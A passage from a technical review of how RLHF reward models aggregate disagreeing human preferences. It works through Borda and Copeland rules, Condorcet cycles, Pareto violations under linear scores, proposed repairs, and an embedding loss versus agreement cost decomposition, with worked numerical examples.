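The result for the newer models is more relevant to routing today, and it has several possible explanations. Roy and colleagues suggest that strong models have become so similar that broad categories no longer separate them. Individual votes are also hard to predict when models are close. If the better model in each category wins only 53% of the time, even predictions based on perfect knowledge of the scores would match only 53% of votes. The categories themselves may be unreliable, since they were assigned by a classifier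 trained on MT-Bench's 80 questions. None of the three tests includes a ranking with one score per model, so the success on MT-Bench shows that choosing pairs well helps, but doesn't show that separate scores for each category improve on a single score.

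## One score for people who disagree

A reward model usually gives a response the same score for everyone, although people differ in ways the data don't record. An average of several Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model, as in the earlier example where half the annotators liked a feature and half disliked it.

Pooling also affects how much each person's preferences count. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer A to B, with a score gap of 0.5, and 40% strongly prefer B, with a gap of 3. The first group picks A 62% of the time and the second picks it 5% of the time, so A wins only 39% of comparisons and gets the lower score, even though most people prefer it. Strong preferences count for more because people who hold them choose more consistently. This effect is limited, since A would still win 37% of comparisons if the second group's gap were 30. The fitted score therefore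 neither gives each person one equal vote nor averages people's scores.

### Borda count

If every response has a free score and people compare all pairs equally often, maximum likelihood ranks the responses by average win rate. In voting theory, the sum of a response's win rates against all the others is its Borda count. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, credit Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) with linking the Borda count to reward modelling, though a 2009 paper had already related Borda voting to Zermelo's rankings.

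The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r_i − r_k) = Borda count of i + ½,

where the sum runs over all responses k, and the ½ comes from the term k = i. The left side is the same increasing function of r_i for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

Now suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

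| Answer | First choice of | Wins against the other two | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% against B, 60% against C | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 40% | 40% against A, 100% against C | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| C | nobody | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.4 | −1.24 |

A is the first choice of a majority and beats both rivals, but B gets the highest score. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A. This happens only because C is in the data, and A would win if the developer removed it. Everyone prefers B to C, so C should be irrelevant to the choice between A and B, but it raises B's score above A's because B wins every comparison with C and A loses some.

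Choosing B may be reasonable, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. The Borda count tends to favour such compromises. The dependence on C is harder to defend, because developers seldom consider this effect when they choose which poor responses to include.

### How often pooling creates cycles

Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, even though no individual's preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, and it produces the same cycle used in earlier sections.

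Such cycles are uncommon among three answers. If three people each rank three answers at random, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings (5.6%) give a majority cycle. With a very large number of people, the figure is 8.8%. But ten answers contain 120 sets of three, which gives many more chances for a cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a result by Liu, Long and colleagues that even with three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) say instead that the result concerns a growing number of annotators. Xiao and colleagues' description is more likely to be right, since the same five people wrote the original result.

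A cycle may not matter much if it involves only poor responses or majorities close to 50%. People also don't rank responses at random. For example, if responses differ only in length, and everyone prefers lengths closer to their own ideal, majority preferences can't form a cycle. The human data described earlier contained little evidence of strong cycles.

### When each pair has one label

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well if its reward models can fail to rank a majority's favourite first. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. In their analysis, every pair of responses to a prompt is assumed to get exactly one label, so the fit ranks the responses by number of wins. A response that beats all the others must come first, because every other response has lost at least once. If the labels are consistent with a single ranking, the fit reproduces it.

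This is correct, but the "majority" for each pair is then one person, so the theorem guarantees agreement with the labels and not with the population. In the example above, suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs. A wins both its comparisons, and so comes first, 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and in the other 24% the labels form a cycle and the scores tie. If one randomly chosen person labels all three pairs, A comes first 60% of the time, which is the chance that this person belongs to the majority.

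A reward model also uses the same weights for every prompt. If different people label similar answers to similar prompts, the network will average their choices, and the Borda problem can return. So collecting one label per pair seems a weak explanation for the success of RLHF. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and attribute it to labelling costs.

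One proposal for datasets with several labels per pair is to replace the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority's choice. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, A has two such wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

Xiao and colleagues also question whether a language model should always give the majority's favourite answer. If three people out of five prefer one of two answers, a model could instead write that answer 60% of the time and the other 40%. With more than two answers, the ratio of any two answers' probabilities would have to match the odds that people prefer one to the other. Xiao and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist only when the pooled preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, so this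 approach has no exact solution when people disagree in ways the model cannot fit.

### Voters as weight vectors

The results so far assume that each response's score can be set independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study linear scores instead, in a framework they call linear social choice. Each response has a known embedding. Each person, or voter, has a weight vector and ranks the responses by the linear score it gives them, without noise. The developer sees the rankings and must choose one weight vector for everyone.

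A linear score cannot produce every ranking. For instance, it cannot rank two responses above a third whose embedding lies midway between theirs.

Ge and colleagues test methods against two requirements from voting theory:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one response to another, it must get the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear score can produce it, the method must return that ranking.

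They prove that a large family of methods violates both. The family includes every method that minimizes a total loss over voters and pairs, where the loss is a convex function of the rejected response's score minus the preferred response's score. The function must also either never decrease or be strictly convex, and it must somewhere be lower than its value for a tie. The Bradley–Terry loss meets these conditions.

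Violating majority consistency isn't surprising, since the Borda count already does. Violating Pareto optimality is more surprising, because it can't happen when the scores are free and every pair is compared equally often. If everyone prefers y to z, then anyone who prefers z to some third response also prefers y to it. So y does at least as well as z against every other response and also beats z, which gives y a higher Borda count.

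### Six responses and a reversed unanimous preference

The proof uses six responses. The numbers below are one instance of the proof for the Bradley–Terry loss, where 70% of voters have weights (1, 3) and 30% have weights (−1, 0).

| Response | Embedding | Score for the 70% | Score for the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 1.15 |
| a' | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.09 |
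| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.61 |
| b' | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.56 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c' | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

Every voter prefers c' to c, yet c gets the higher fitted score. The fit also violates majority consistency, because 70% of voters share a ranking that a linear score can produce, but the fit produces a different ranking.

The majority ranks a, b and c in that order, and the minority ranks them in reverse. If only these three are compared, the best free scores are evenly spaced, with a gap of 0.58 between neighbours. The three points don't lie on a line, so a linear score can match any values for them. The weights (0.58, 0) give exactly these scores, so the linear model fits the comparisons as well as free scores do.

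Adding the copies gives 15 pairs, only one of which compares c with c'. Their embeddings are very close, so this comparison has little influence on the weights, which move only to about (0.53, 0.08). Since c' is lower than c on the first coordinate, which has most of the weight, its score is lower too. This step depends on linearity. With six free scores, the model could put c' above c without changing the other gaps, but with only two weights it would have to fit the other comparisons worse.

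The published proof gives the majority's weights as (1, 1), which would make the majority prefer c to c'. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the proof contains an incorrect value and that the result holds after correcting it. Weights of (1, 3) work.

The reversed scores are only 0.05 apart, so a policy trained on them would hardly favour c over c'. The error in the predicted probability is much larger, since the model gives c' a 49% chance of winning but c' wins every time. This could easily happen with an answer and a copy of it that has a typo.

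Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the reversal as a trade-off among comparisons. When voters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. With the weights limited, fitting favors the comparisons that affect the loss most, which are the frequent ones and those between responses with very different embeddings.

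They also think the result matters more when the voters are principles instead of people. A large group is seldom unanimous, but a developer might have an AI system compare responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and one response is often better on all three. A violation then means that a response can be worse on every principle and still get a higher reward.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible scores if their flexibility is fixed in advance. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. In the polynomial case, their example has enough responses to determine every coefficient, which leaves no freedom to rank the one unanimous pair correctly. Eight responses are enough for quadratic scores. These are worst-case constructions, so they don't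 show how often a real reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

### Repairs that change the rule

Replacing each pair's votes with the majority's choice, as Xiao and colleagues propose, restores majority consistency for linear scores too, but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate Pareto optimality, because that choice is the same whether the vote was unanimous or close.

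The paper's method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, therefore handles unanimous preferences separately. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the remaining responses that some linear score could place there while respecting every unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. Each check for a suitable score is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of responses. The method satisfies both requirements. If a majority ranks a response first, the method does too, and moving the winner up in someone's ranking never makes it lose.

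In the six-response example, this method returns the majority's ranking, so the other 30% of voters have no influence beyond the one pair on which everyone agrees. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is always desirable. With two groups of voters, majority consistency requires a complete switch from the first group's ranking to the second's when the second group's share passes 50%, and a compromise may be better.

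Leximax Copeland also determines only a ranking. Many weight vectors produce the same ranking with different score gaps, and reinforcement learning depends on those gaps. Ge and colleagues present the work as theory and don't claim that it outperforms existing training methods.

### Repairs that change the data

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the comparisons. They prove that fitted linear scores satisfy Pareto optimality, even for pairs nobody has compared, if the embedding differences between compared items all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two voters' weights point in different directions. Among weight vectors of a given length, a voter's loss then depends only on the angle to that voter's own weights. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them towards the direction everyone prefers could reduce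 their angle to every voter's weights and lower the loss, so they couldn't have been the best fit.

Both conditions on the differences matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which Pareto optimality fails when the directions are uniform but the lengths vary. Majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold.

A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each embedding difference by its length before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this alone changes the fitted weights to about (0.4, 1.3) and moves c' above c. Making the directions uniform is much harder, since a few directions accounted for most of the variation in the DEPO experiments described earlier. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones to even out the directions, but they haven't proved how close to uniform the data must be.

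Nasipuri and colleagues take the embeddings and comparisons as given and measure how far a linear score is from satisfying the requirements. They add a free term, called slack, to each response's linear score. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which the majority's choice in every pair leads by at least a margin η. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because larger weights could otherwise make any lead as big as needed. If the majorities form cycles, the method first drops enough pairs to break them, but it never drops a unanimous pair. The program always has a solution, even when no linear score satisfies the requirements.

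Slack can't help with new responses, so a developer would keep only the weights, and minimizing slack can produce bad ones. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with four responses, each with a single feature, and one voter. From best to worst, the voter ranks the responses with features −1, −2, 60 and −3. Minimizing slack gives a negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs, although a positive weight would reverse only two. Their second program therefore adds a penalty for pairs in which the linear part alone falls short of the margin. With a penalty of strength 30, the program gives a positive weight.

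Both programs were tested on data from the Habermas Machine, a project in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The test used 500 sampled topics and embeddings with 768 coordinates. The table shows how often the linear part alone reversed the group's preference.

| Method | All majority pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest slack | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
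| Slack with penalty | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |

The difference is large, but the comparison favours the new programs. They are designed to order majority pairs correctly, and the experiment counts errors on the same pairs they were given. The Bradley–Terry fit is meant to match individual votes, so a majority of three to two counts as weak evidence. With 768 weights, the programs may also have fitted details that wouldn't carry over to new topics. The Bradley–Terry fit also reversed about one in 45 unanimous pairs, which is more worrying than its other errors because those pairs involve no disagreement.

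### Embedding loss and agreement cost

Dong and colleagues ask whether richer embeddings help when people disagree. An embedding determines which responses a reward model can tell apart, since two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Let p be the pooled probability that people prefer y to y', and let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the embedding can't distinguish from this one. The excess loss is how far the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, which a model would achieve by predicting p exactly. It has two parts:

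excess loss = average of KL(p‖p̃) + average of KL(p̃‖σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y'))).

The first part, the embedding loss, measures what the model loses by treating different responses as the same. The second part, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single score fits the probabilities after they are averaged over pairs that the embedding can't distinguish. The split is exact because the model makes the same prediction for all such pairs, so the fitted model depends only on the average of p over them.

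Suppose A, B and C form the two-thirds cycle, and each beats a fourth response, D, 88% of the time. People compare all six pairs equally often, and the model uses the best scores each embedding allows.

| What the embedding distinguishes | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.191 | 0 | 0.191 |
| D from the other three | 0.028 | 0 | 0.028 |
| All four responses | 0 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

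Distinguishing D from the rest is a large improvement. Distinguishing A, B and C from each other exposes the cycle, which no score can represent, so the agreement cost rises, but the embedding loss falls by exactly the same amount. The model predicts 50% for each pair in the cycle with either embedding, because it can't tell the responses apart with the simpler one and 50% is the best a score can do with the richer one.

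Moving to a richer embedding cannot raise the best attainable total if the embeddings are nested, meaning that the richer one keeps every distinction the simpler one makes, and if the head can compute any function of the embedding. Every score available with the simpler embedding is then also available with the richer one. The agreement cost can still rise, but never by more than the embedding loss falls.

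### The lower bound

Dong and colleagues nevertheless describe a tradeoff in which both the smallest and the largest embeddings can be suboptimal. Their main theorem gives a lower bound for an embedding with d dimensions:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)·P.

Here e is the average of (p − p̃)², δ is any number between 0 and ½, and ℓ is the log-odds of ½ + δ. P, computed from the averaged probabilities p̃, is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain lopsided pairs.

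For the two-thirds cycle alone, with an embedding that distinguishes all three responses and δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.012. The true excess loss is 0.038. (It was 0.057 earlier, but Dong and colleagues draw the two responses independently, so a third of their pairs compare a response with itself and add no loss.)

The bound applies only to rewards whose predictions are never more extreme than p̃. Dong and colleagues call this restriction mild, but it can exclude the best-fitting scores. In the earlier example with a typo, people were evenly split between the clean answer and a different answer, while the best fit predicted 68%. The restriction would force those two answers and the copy with the typo to have equal scores. The model would then predict 50% for the clean answer against the copy, although people choose the clean answer 99% of the time.

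The bound also can't identify the best embedding dimension, so it doesn't imply that an intermediate one is best. Dong and colleagues prove that P is at least a constant minus 3e/δ². Substituting this into the theorem gives a bound equal to a constant minus at least 22e, whatever δ is. As the embedding becomes richer, e falls and this combined bound rises, while the best loss attainable with an unrestricted head falls or stays the same. These trends are compatible because a lower bound can be far below the actual loss.

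### Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench

Dong and colleagues tested the tradeoff on simulated preferences and three datasets of real human judgments: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot conversations). They converted the Jester ratings to comparisons and used a pretrained language model to embed the items in all three datasets. At each dimension, they grouped the items that the embedding didn't distinguish and fitted one score per group.

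As the dimension increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets. This supports the decomposition. The rising agreement cost means that finer distinctions revealed preferences that a single score couldn't fit. Dong and colleagues also report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

With nested groups and the best score for each group, the total can stay level after that minimum but can't rise. So the scores probably weren't the best possible, or the groups on the real data weren't nested. Dong and colleagues fitted the scores by gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped too early when there were many groups. Overfitting is a less likely cause, because they measured the loss on the full dataset instead of on held-out comparisons.

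The tests with DPO have a clearer problem. The researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit scores within each group, without refitting them for each embedding. As the groups get finer, the averages approach the policy's own scores, which could fit the preferences better or worse than the averages do. A minimum in those curves therefore depends on that policy and doesn't show the best that DPO could achieve with the embedding.

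Dong and colleagues also consider repeated training. Each round multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its score, up to a constant factor, then refits the embedding and reward. They prove that this process can settle only when all the responses it still produces have the same score. Unlike standard RLHF, their update has no penalty that pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference. Without one, any difference in score keeps shifting probability to the higher-scoring response, so this result doesn't depend on people disagreeing.

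With few comparisons, a smaller embedding may still predict new choices better than a richer one, because its scores are easier to estimate. More comparisons can reduce the richer embedding's estimation error, but not the error from giving everyone the same scores. Reducing that error requires a different kind of model, such as one with a separate weight vector for each person.
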